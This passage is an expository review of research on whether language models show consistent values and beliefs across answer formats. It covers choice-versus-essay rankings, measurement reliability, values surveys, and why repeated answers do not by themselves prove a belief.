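Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between A and B, so it matters whether the values in its choices also appear in its longer answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the two in a base model and a post-trained model from each of five families of small models. It used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food without asking. Each dilemma had two possible actions, both labeled with values from a list of 301, such as honesty or privacy.

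For the short answers, a model chose an action. The researchers then estimated how strongly it favoured each value, using a method that video game companies use to work out individual players' skill from team results. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on its most important values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value got a higher score the earlier it first appeared.

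The two rankings of values were only weakly correlated, though post-training modestly improved the match. The rankings from 10 and 20 arguments resembled each other more than either resembled the ranking from 5. On 63 broader questions about subjects such as crime and automation, rankings from answers of different lengths generally agreed even less.

A weak correlation between two measurements can arise because the attitude changes or because the measurements are noisy. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning how well each one agrees with a repeat of itself, then

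$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

If both tasks have a reliability of 0.6, even two identical sets of values would show a correlation of only 0.6. Noise probably explains part of the result for at least one model, OLMo 7B, whose rankings varied a good deal when Nair and Wang sampled the long answers repeatedly. The two tasks also differ in more than length. For example, someone who chooses to confront the friend may still open an essay with the case for keeping the peace.

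The results are good reason not to assume that a small model will express the same values in essays as in multiple-choice answers. They don't show that the models have no stable values, and larger models may be more consistent. No comparable test covers the models that did best in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.

### Stable answers and stable attitudes

The case that a model has a belief or preference is strongest when a number inferred from one kind of answer predicts a different kind. The most capable models met this standard for beliefs about kidney disease, Werewolf players and experiments. The evidence for preferences is patchier. The choice of paintings and the leisure questions suggest preferences that extend beyond one format, but the 94 per cent accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman report comes from using A-or-B choices to predict more A-or-B choices, so it supports only a stable response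 to that format.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that models have values of their own, which they define as a stable structure of preferences behind a model's judgements. They sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the values in the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly, and 11 of 21 representative models had less varied values than the people of any country in the survey. But narrowing could also make a model's survey answers unusually uniform without creating a preference that affects anything else the model does.

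They also report that models can repeat wrong answers. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to guess the emoji that went with a tweet, five times per tweet at a temperature of 0.2. Consistency, the share of runs that gave the most common answer, exceeded accuracy by 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. The models could still have had beliefs about the emojis, since people repeat false beliefs too.

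Even perfect repetition would not show that a model holds a belief, because repetition has many other possible causes. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it can produce the same answer every time even when the model's probabilities are split 51/49 between two answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave 47 when asked for a random number, but it would be odd to conclude that it believed 47 was more random than 46.

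The tests described here can also miss a belief when a model always gives the same answer. If a model recommends screening for all 500 patients in every run, its decisions are perfectly stable, but a researcher can't tell from them which patients it thinks are ill. To tell, the researcher needs answers that change with the evidence about the patient and stay the same when only the framing changes.

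An assistant might name *Middlemarch* as the greatest novel in 100 runs out of 100. A researcher could test whether this is a judgement about the book by asking for the greatest novel written in French. If the assistant still names *Middlemarch*, which George Eliot wrote in English, its matching answers are probably a fixed response to the words "greatest novel".
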